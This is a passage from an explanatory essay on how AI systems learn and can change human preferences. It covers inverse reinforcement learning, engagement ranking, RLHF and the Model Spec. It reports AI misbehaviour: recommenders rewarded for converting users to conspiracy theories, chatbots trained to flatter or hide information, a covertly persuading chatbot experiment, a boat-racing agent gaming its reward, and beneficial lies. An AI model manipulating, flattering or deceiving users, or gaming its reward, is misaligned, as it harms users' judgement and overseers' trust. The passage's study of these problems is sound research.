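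The park scores higher only if *w* is more than 1/7. She could weight each rating by how long residents hold it. If the campaign takes one year to work and its effect then lasts nine years, *w* is 1/10, and the campaign scores 8.3 to the park's 8. A longer-lasting effect would raise the campaign's score further.

The calculation also assumes that a point means the same before and after the campaign. Robbins doubted that anyone could compare two people's satisfaction, and comparing one person's satisfaction before and after their preferences change raises a similar doubt. Asking residents later whether the county chose well won't help. Those who got the park would still rate it above the empty plain, and those who saw the campaign might well prefer the plain, so either decision would look right in hindsight.

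Counting only the earlier preferences rules out the campaign, but it would also rule out much of education. Many children would rather play than learn to read, and are later glad that somebody made them learn.

The philosopher Alexandra Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it is sometimes right to satisfy people by changing what they want. Her example is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. No singing lessons will help, so her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport. Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. If only the amount of preference satisfaction matters, everyone ought to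 be plugged into the machine.

Even if people don't want anyone to tamper with their preferences, the machine can change that wish first, and then it violates nothing they still want. Zinke considers a rule that planners should satisfy people's actual preferences where they can and change them only where they can't. The rule handles both of her cases well, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because the natural reasons for it are about people's autonomy and being the author of one's own preferences. A theory on which only the amount of satisfaction matters has no obvious place for either.

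Derek Parfit's drug case, which Zinke quotes, is simpler. Parfit tells you, "I am about to make your life go better," and injects you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you all you need. You will have 365 more satisfied desires a year, but hardly anyone would think their life had improved.

Parfit suggested that a preference theorist should count only people's preferences about their whole lives, or about long stretches of them. Most people would rather not be addicts, even if they satisfied their desire for the drug every morning. This solves the problem of the drug as long as the drug doesn't change those broader preferences, but not the problem of Zinke's machine, which would change them too.

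Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* is about people whose choices will change what they value, such as someone deciding whether to have a child. He proposes that they treat their past, present and future selves as members of a group and choose the option with the highest weighted average of those selves' utilities. Past selves may deserve some weight, for instance because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

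The planner's formula for the flood plain was a simple average of this kind, and its result depends heavily on the weights. When someone decides about her own life, it seems reasonable to let her set the weights, within limits. A planner who decides for other people would be choosing the weights and also helping to determine which future selves will exist to be counted. She could sway the result, much as a government could sway an election by granting citizenship to its supporters just beforehand.

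### AI systems that change what their users want

Software that deals with the same person every day can change what that person wants, as a publicity campaign might, without anyone planning it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where an AI system's actions can change how a person scores its later actions.

In the main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now score the first showing at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. One showing therefore gives a total of −100, two give 0, three give 100 and ten give 800. If doing nothing is worth 0 to him now, a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it can expect to show him conspiracy theories at least three times.

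Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows what five of them would have the system do to Bob.

| Scores that count | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has time for three showings | Rewards the system for changing him |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has time for only one | Ignores his original objection |
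| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one | Holds people to views they might outgrow |
| Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help people develop better than they would have anyway |
| Every score Bob might come to have, each of which must favour acting over doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

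According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn over long periods to maximise clicks come close to the first objective. The usual way of training chatbots resembles the second, because it uses people's ratings of finished answers. This training can reward a chatbot for flattering people or hiding information from them, as long as they end up approving.

A developer could protect Bob by making the system look only one step ahead, because the first showing carries a penalty of 100 and the system would ignore any later gain from changing him. But such a system would favor clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but makes people trust the system less later. Serving a person's starting preferences can also backfire. In a case adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him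 into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

None of the eight objectives works well everywhere. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose Bob is a frightened patient who dreads physiotherapy but would value it after the first session. The scores could again be −100 and +100, but many people would want the system to encourage him. They judge the two cases differently because of what they think of physiotherapy and conspiracy theories, which the scores don't include.

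Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people form their preferences partly through using AI systems, so developers can't avoid influencing what users want and should try to govern that influence. They propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a user's well-being within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not add to conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
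- Reflective endorsement: she should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: it may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

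The constraints work better together than separately. A system could pass the test of reflective endorsement by changing Bob until he approved of what it had done, as with the second objective in the table. A limit on influence makes that harder, but it treats all change alike, so moving Bob towards conspiracy theories counts as much against the limit as moving him away from them. The rule about factual beliefs distinguishes the two, at least where the evidence is clear.

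Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch, with no experiment and no way to measure the quantities in their formulas. They also acknowledge that deciding which changes count as improvements requires a value judgement. For example, they think a limit based on how a person would have developed without the system is unsuitable for an addict, who may need to change a great deal.

### What eight weeks of covert argument did

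How much AI systems change people is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how they try. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. It didn't say that it was trying to persuade anyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

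The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure combining three questions, the covert argument had a statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

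One reason is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never encountered the subject. The brief mentions also seem to have been unpersuasive. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the subject heard the arguments more than twice as often as people with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did, and was less willing to recommend it.

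This is reassuring about a company that might secretly instruct its chatbot to promote a policy, but less reassuring about Bob. Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a single policy, not what people wanted for their own lives. Their chatbot followed a restrained instruction, whereas Carroll and colleagues are concerned with systems that learn from their users which kinds of influence are effective. A video feed can also influence people with every video it picks, while a chatbot has to wait until the conversation turns to the right subject. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, so ordinary use of a platform can affect people's attitudes even when nobody is arguing with them.

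The 21-point shift should worry anyone who plans to use a chatbot to find out what people want. The researchers measured it straight after the conversation, and some of it may have faded. In a related test with the same chatbot, a shift in attitudes to social media had shrunk by about 40 per cent after three weeks. A county that consults residents through a chatbot should therefore record their views before the chatbot presents any arguments, and ask again some weeks afterwards. If the answers differ, the residents may have learned something about the flood plain, or the chatbot may have persuaded them without teaching them anything. The county should find out which before it counts either set.

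## What can a machine learn about values from observed choices?

A chatbot can ask a resident why she wants a park, but most software has to work from what people do. A video service records what its users watch, and a navigation app records which roads they take. Engineers use such records to build a learned objective, which a machine infers from people's choices or ratings instead of getting directly from a programmer. The machine then pursues that objective on people's behalf, so it matters whether their choices show what they value or only what they tend to do.

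### How a machine infers an objective

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer normally writes the reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, but this is hard to get right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a system that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The system found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course.

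In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes how somebody behaves and looks for a reward function that would explain the behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to revealed preference in economics and point out that the accuracy needed depends on what the reward function is for. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy a good driver can use any reward function that produces good driving, but a machine that is supposed to serve the driver needs one that is right about what she wants.

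Chatbot developers mostly use a different method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to fit a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the kind of answers people tend to pick. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

Both methods need an assumption about how people's choices depend on reward. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. It says that people usually choose the option with the higher reward but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the difference is large. For two options A and B:

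P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(R_A − R_B))

Here P is the probability of choosing an option, R is its reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose Ana takes the toll road on 80 mornings out of 100 and the free road on the other 20. With β set to 1, the machine infers:

R_toll − R_free = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

The formula can also predict choices the machine has never observed. If Ana takes the free road over the train 80 per cent of the time, the gap between those two is also 1.39. The gap between the toll road and the train is then 2.77, so the formula predicts that she will choose the toll road over the train about 94 per cent of the time.

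### What the number leaves out

The machine infers the same number, 1.39, whether Ana takes the toll road for the view, to keep her promise to the parents at the school, or out of temptation or habit. How best to help her depends on the reason. If the school closes, the promise no longer matters and she would rather save the toll. If she drives that way out of habit, she might be grateful for a reminder that the other road is free. A machine that has learned only the number will book the toll road for her in every case.

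More detailed observations would help. If Ana takes the free road during school holidays, the machine can infer that the school affects her choice. But it still can't determine whether she is keeping a promise or avoiding the traffic at the school gate.

The value of β is another assumption. If Ana chooses more reliably and β is 2, the same 80 mornings imply a gap of only 0.69. A careful person with a weak preference and a careless person with a strong one can therefore make identical choices. This doesn't change how the machine ranks the two roads for Ana, but it matters when a developer combines many people's choices. If the developer sets β to 1 for everyone, people who choose consistently will seem to care more than people who are easily distracted, and will get more weight. The choice of β therefore still involves Robbins's problem of comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

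Combining people's choices also hides disagreement. If 80 people always prefer one answer and 20 always prefer the other, the reward model infers the same gap of 1.39 as it did for Ana. If the group splits evenly, the gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem would remain even if a machine knew exactly what a person would do in every situation. To explain her behaviour, it needs a reward function and a "planner", their name for whatever turns her goals into actions, including all her biases. Many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behaviour. Suppose Ana always takes the toll road:

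| Explanation | Ana's reward | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | High for the toll road | Takes the option with the most reward |
| Anti-rational | High for the free road | Takes the option with the least reward |
| No goal | Zero for everything | Follows a fixed rule that leads to the toll road |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing her further can't show which is correct. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the machine can assume any planner. So whatever the machine does for her, it can't rule out a reward function under which its choice is at least half as bad for her as the worst possible mistake.

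Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, and the anti-rational Ana seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A planner and a reward together determine a person's behaviour, so a program that describes them can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour.
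2. Each explanation in the table needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two more. For the rational explanation, the extra line says that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
3. So these explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation has to include more, such as which of her choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were.
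5. So a machine that prefers simple explanations will prefer the ones in the table to the sensible one.

If a sensible explanation fits a person's choices, so does another that is almost as simple, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always chooses badly. The two explanations differ only by two minus signs, one on what the person wants and one on how they choose.

Step 4 is a plausible conjecture. In a well-known experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of these people's behavior has to include the size of the effect in each case. It also has to include a judgment on problems like Allais's gambles, where people disagree about what is rational. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is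 the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable.

They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

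Some of the assumptions the machine needs are uncontroversial. An engineer can safely rule out, for example, that Ana wants the opposite of everything she chooses. It is much harder to say which of her choices are mistakes. The machine could ask her, but her answers are behaviour too, and it would have to assume that she is sincere and understands herself. That is usually reasonable, but people's judgements of their own values can vary with the order of the questions, so an engineer who relies on them still has to decide which answers to trust. Bernheim's method requires a similar decision about which choices deserve deference.

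### When the model of the chooser is wrong

In practice, engineers avoid this ambiguity by assuming a particular model of how people choose, but the model is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate doubt anyone will ever build a perfectly accurate one, except perhaps for very narrow tasks, so they ask whether a nearly accurate model leads to a nearly accurate reward.

A machine can badly misjudge a person's values if it ignores her present bias. When a smoker with this bias has the chance to smoke, a cigarette seems worth +1 to her, so by the Boltzmann formula she will smoke about 73 per cent of the time. A machine that assumes she gives full weight to the future will infer that a cigarette is worth +1 to her when it is actually worth −4, and it will buy her cigarettes if it acts on that inference.

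A better model can fix this. Suppose the machine knows that she gives half weight to anything later, and also observes what she chooses the night before, when smoking seems to her to be worth −2. It can then solve for the pleasure (*p*) and the harm (*c*):

*p* − 0.5*c* = 1

0.5*p* − 0.5*c* = −2

This gives the correct values, *p* = 6 and *c* = 10. But the machine can recover her reward only because the engineer told it what kind of mistake she makes, since the same choices also fit a smoker who underestimates the pleasure in advance.

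Skalse and Abate's survey of the field describes similar successes. Owain Evans and colleagues developed methods for inferring the preferences of people who discount the future in roughly this way, and Singh and colleagues did the same for people who dislike risk. Cao and colleagues showed that observing someone in several environments reduces the ambiguity, but they assumed a particular kind of noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves.

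Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have the machine learn people's biases from data instead of having an engineer list them. This requires assumptions, for instance that people are close to rational, or that the machine can first observe them on tasks where it already knows the goal. Even with these assumptions, the researchers ran into significant practical difficulties. Freedman and colleagues studied an error unrelated to biases, and found that a machine can go catastrophically wrong if it is mistaken about which options a person was choosing from. Tony, who ate at Bella Napoli because he thought Vesuvio was closed, is a mild example.

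### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies learn from choices on a large scale. They typically rank posts by how likely each user is to respond, such as by replying, sharing or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The tweets appeared in random order, and users weren't told which list each came from.

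Users rated the tweets that Twitter selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in a chronological list, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in that list. Twitter's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and it left users feeling worse about that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking, which by the usual logic of revealed preference means they prefer it.

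One remedy would be to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues tried this with the same tweets, the resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's considered answers can therefore be partisan too. The researchers got a better result by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, which added a value judgement that the ratings didn't contain. They had only about twenty tweets per user to rearrange, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

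More recent evidence from the same platform, now called X, is similar. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared how users ranked 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts had a slightly negative correlation with users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

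Replies may explain part of this. Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against their values. People often reply because they object to a post. According to documentation that Epstein and colleagues cite, X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post she hates may therefore be shown more posts like it. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and didn't test the cause experimentally.

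These results cast more doubt on some kinds of behaviour as evidence of people's values than on behaviour in general. Following an account and reposting a message are fairly deliberate acts, and they matched people's values better than replies did. A company could learn a better objective from the same users by giving deliberate choices more weight, but it would have to decide which choices those are, and it can't determine that by counting clicks.

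### Ratings that reward flattery

Rating an answer is more deliberate than clicking on a post, but people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters its users and agrees with them. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people get advice about personal conflicts from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In both, people who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

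Training a chatbot on these people's ratings would make it more sycophantic. The ratings accurately reflected which answers people liked, but liking an answer is poor evidence that it was good advice, and worse evidence that it was good for the other person in the quarrel.

Training can also exaggerate a mild preference for flattery. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally informative plain one 60 per cent of the time. The inferred reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. In the standard form of this training, the best strategy for the chatbot is:

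new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(gap / *k*)

Here *k* is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally flattered people half the time and *k* is 0.1, the new odds of flattery are about 58 to 1, so it will flatter them 98 per cent of the time. The raters preferred flattery only slightly, choosing the plain answer 40 per cent of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training method or a combination was responsible for sycophancy. It traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes a chatbot more sycophantic. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because asking raters which response is better can't separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. That is true of collecting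 more of the same data. If raters choose flattery 60 per cent of the time, a million more comparisons will only measure that figure more precisely. But developers can also change who does the rating and what they know. Raters might well choose differently if they checked the facts first or, when a user had asked about a quarrel, saw how it turned out a month later.

### The case against matching preferences

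Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people's preferences are the wrong target, even for a developer who treats flattery as a measurement error and keeps looking for the real ones. They use "preferentist" for a group of views that dominate research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. These views hold that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, and that rational agents maximise expected utility. They also hold that an AI system serving one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

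Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a reward function puts everything a person cares about on a single scale, although she may have no settled view of how much one thing is worth in terms of another. They think learned rewards suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trades. A navigation app can reasonably learn how many dollars Ana will pay to save ten minutes. But a general-purpose assistant has to help her with her job, her health and her children, and what she wants may change over time or between settings. They also point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a perfectly consistent assistant could serve terrible ones.

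Their alternative is to give each AI system standards that suit its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. Human professions already work somewhat like this. An accountant follows her client's wishes about how to invest but won't falsify his tax return, and she doesn't need a complete ranking of his preferences to know that she shouldn't. The council and the residents might agree that a chatbot consulting residents about the flood plain must present the arguments for each project and must not promote the one the planner favours. Anyone could check whether it followed these rules, but it would be much harder to check whether it had maximised residents' satisfaction.

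This proposal is promising for roles whose duties people broadly agree on. Where they disagree, somebody has to settle the standards, and the difficulties of voting and bargaining return. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preference matching, but argue that negotiation could endorse the participants' bad values. If bribery is normal in a place, for example, the agreed standards might allow an assistant to arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead require every system to be competent at achieving the user's goals within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that honesty has to be a limit rather than another goal, because a system that pursued only results would learn to tell beneficial lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

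Most people would accept a rule against fabricated evidence, and it is easier to apply than a theory of the good life. But Kazeev and Phan admit that laws can be unjust, and they let the user's goal determine what competence means. Their limits would stop a chatbot from lying to a man to please him, but are no guide to helping him weigh his career against his marriage.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want machines to represent values in a way that would help with such questions. They argue that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. When a man puts his career first, his choices look the same whether he is ambitious or afraid of what others will think. They add that the problem gets worse as information moves through institutions. A user's wish for friendship becomes an engagement metric for the software, then a count of daily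 users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for its investors.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people value things and how their values support one another. If someone asks for help with her health, an assistant with such a model might learn that she cares about having energy and enjoying life, not about living as long as possible. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A model that separates values from addictions also needs a view about what counts as a value. They would base that view on what people endorse on reflection, which raises the familiar questions about informed preferences again.

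### How researchers use preferences, and what people ask for

Preferences dominate research on aligning AI with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 frequently cited papers and found that 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for values and 87 per cent relied on maximising some measure of utility. They also found that 79 per cent of the papers did not define values and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

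These percentages are approximate, because the readers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values. The selection also favours work on preferences, because Smart and colleagues chose papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential ones, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The review is good evidence about research in that tradition, but weaker evidence about other ways of studying values in AI.

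People say more complicated things when they can use their own words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49 per cent mentioned it, and most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter. Some took truthfulness to mean giving sources, others giving expert opinion, and others sharing unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human a system should seem and how strictly it should refuse requests.

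Many people also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do if someone asks. A choice between two answers can't record that distinction, nor can it show why the person chose as she did or whether she was thinking of her own convenience or of what would be good for everyone. People's own answers averaged only 40 words and came from English speakers doing paid online work, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as first thoughts. Two people who independently classified a sample of these answers agreed only moderately.

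### Why developers still rely on preferences

The obvious reply to these critics is that developers have no better evidence. A negotiated standard depends on what the negotiators say they can accept, and a thick model of value depends on what people endorse. Someone who ignored all such evidence would have to rely on her own view of what is good for people, which may also be wrong or biased.

Some researchers defend learning from feedback because it doesn't require them to settle moral questions first. Jan Leike and others, quoted by Smart and colleagues, describe their method as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided they can supply enough feedback. Collin Burns and others similarly write that nobody has to solve hard questions about human values before making a powerful system safe enough to avoid catastrophe. That seems right for some purposes, since people with very different values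 can agree that a system shouldn't help anyone release a deadly virus, and can give useful feedback on whether it does. The argument is less convincing for a system that gives marriage advice, because feedback on that advice depends on the values in dispute.

A machine needs evidence about what people want, but that need doesn't settle what it should maximise. A doctor can ask how much pain a patient feels without making it her aim to get the lowest possible answer. Similarly, a developer can use people's choices as evidence and check them against other evidence, such as whether users later regret them. This is close to Hausman's view of preferences as evidence of well-being. This approach is more demanding than fitting a reward model, because developers have to say what the choices are evidence of.

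### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also publish written objectives, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value.

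Instructions avoid some of the problems with observed choices. If Ana tells an assistant to book the free road, the assistant doesn't have to work out whether her past trips reflected taste, duty or habit. She is also exercising authority over her own affairs, which she wasn't doing when an app recorded her drives. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends following instructions instead of the model's own view of what is good, partly for the political reason that the company doesn't want models to rule on moral questions.

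The Model Spec defers to users only within limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", which is closer to protecting choice than to satisfying preferences. The boundaries on harm rest on a judgement about what matters, which users can't override.

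Edelman and colleagues criticise documents of this kind, including an earlier Model Spec, because plain text leaves unclear what values are and how they fit together, so vague principles have to be revised constantly as new cases come up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases.

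Conflicting instructions can make it hard to tell what a person wants. Suppose Ana tells her assistant in January never to book the toll road again, because she is trying to save money. In March she is running late and tells it to book the toll road. The updated Model Spec has a section on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend, but here the context supports two readings. Ana may have changed her mind, or she may be doing what she asked the assistant to prevent. The assistant could remind her of what she said in January and ask whether she still wants the booking. If she says yes, it has a clear instruction, though it may still not know which choice she will later be glad she made.
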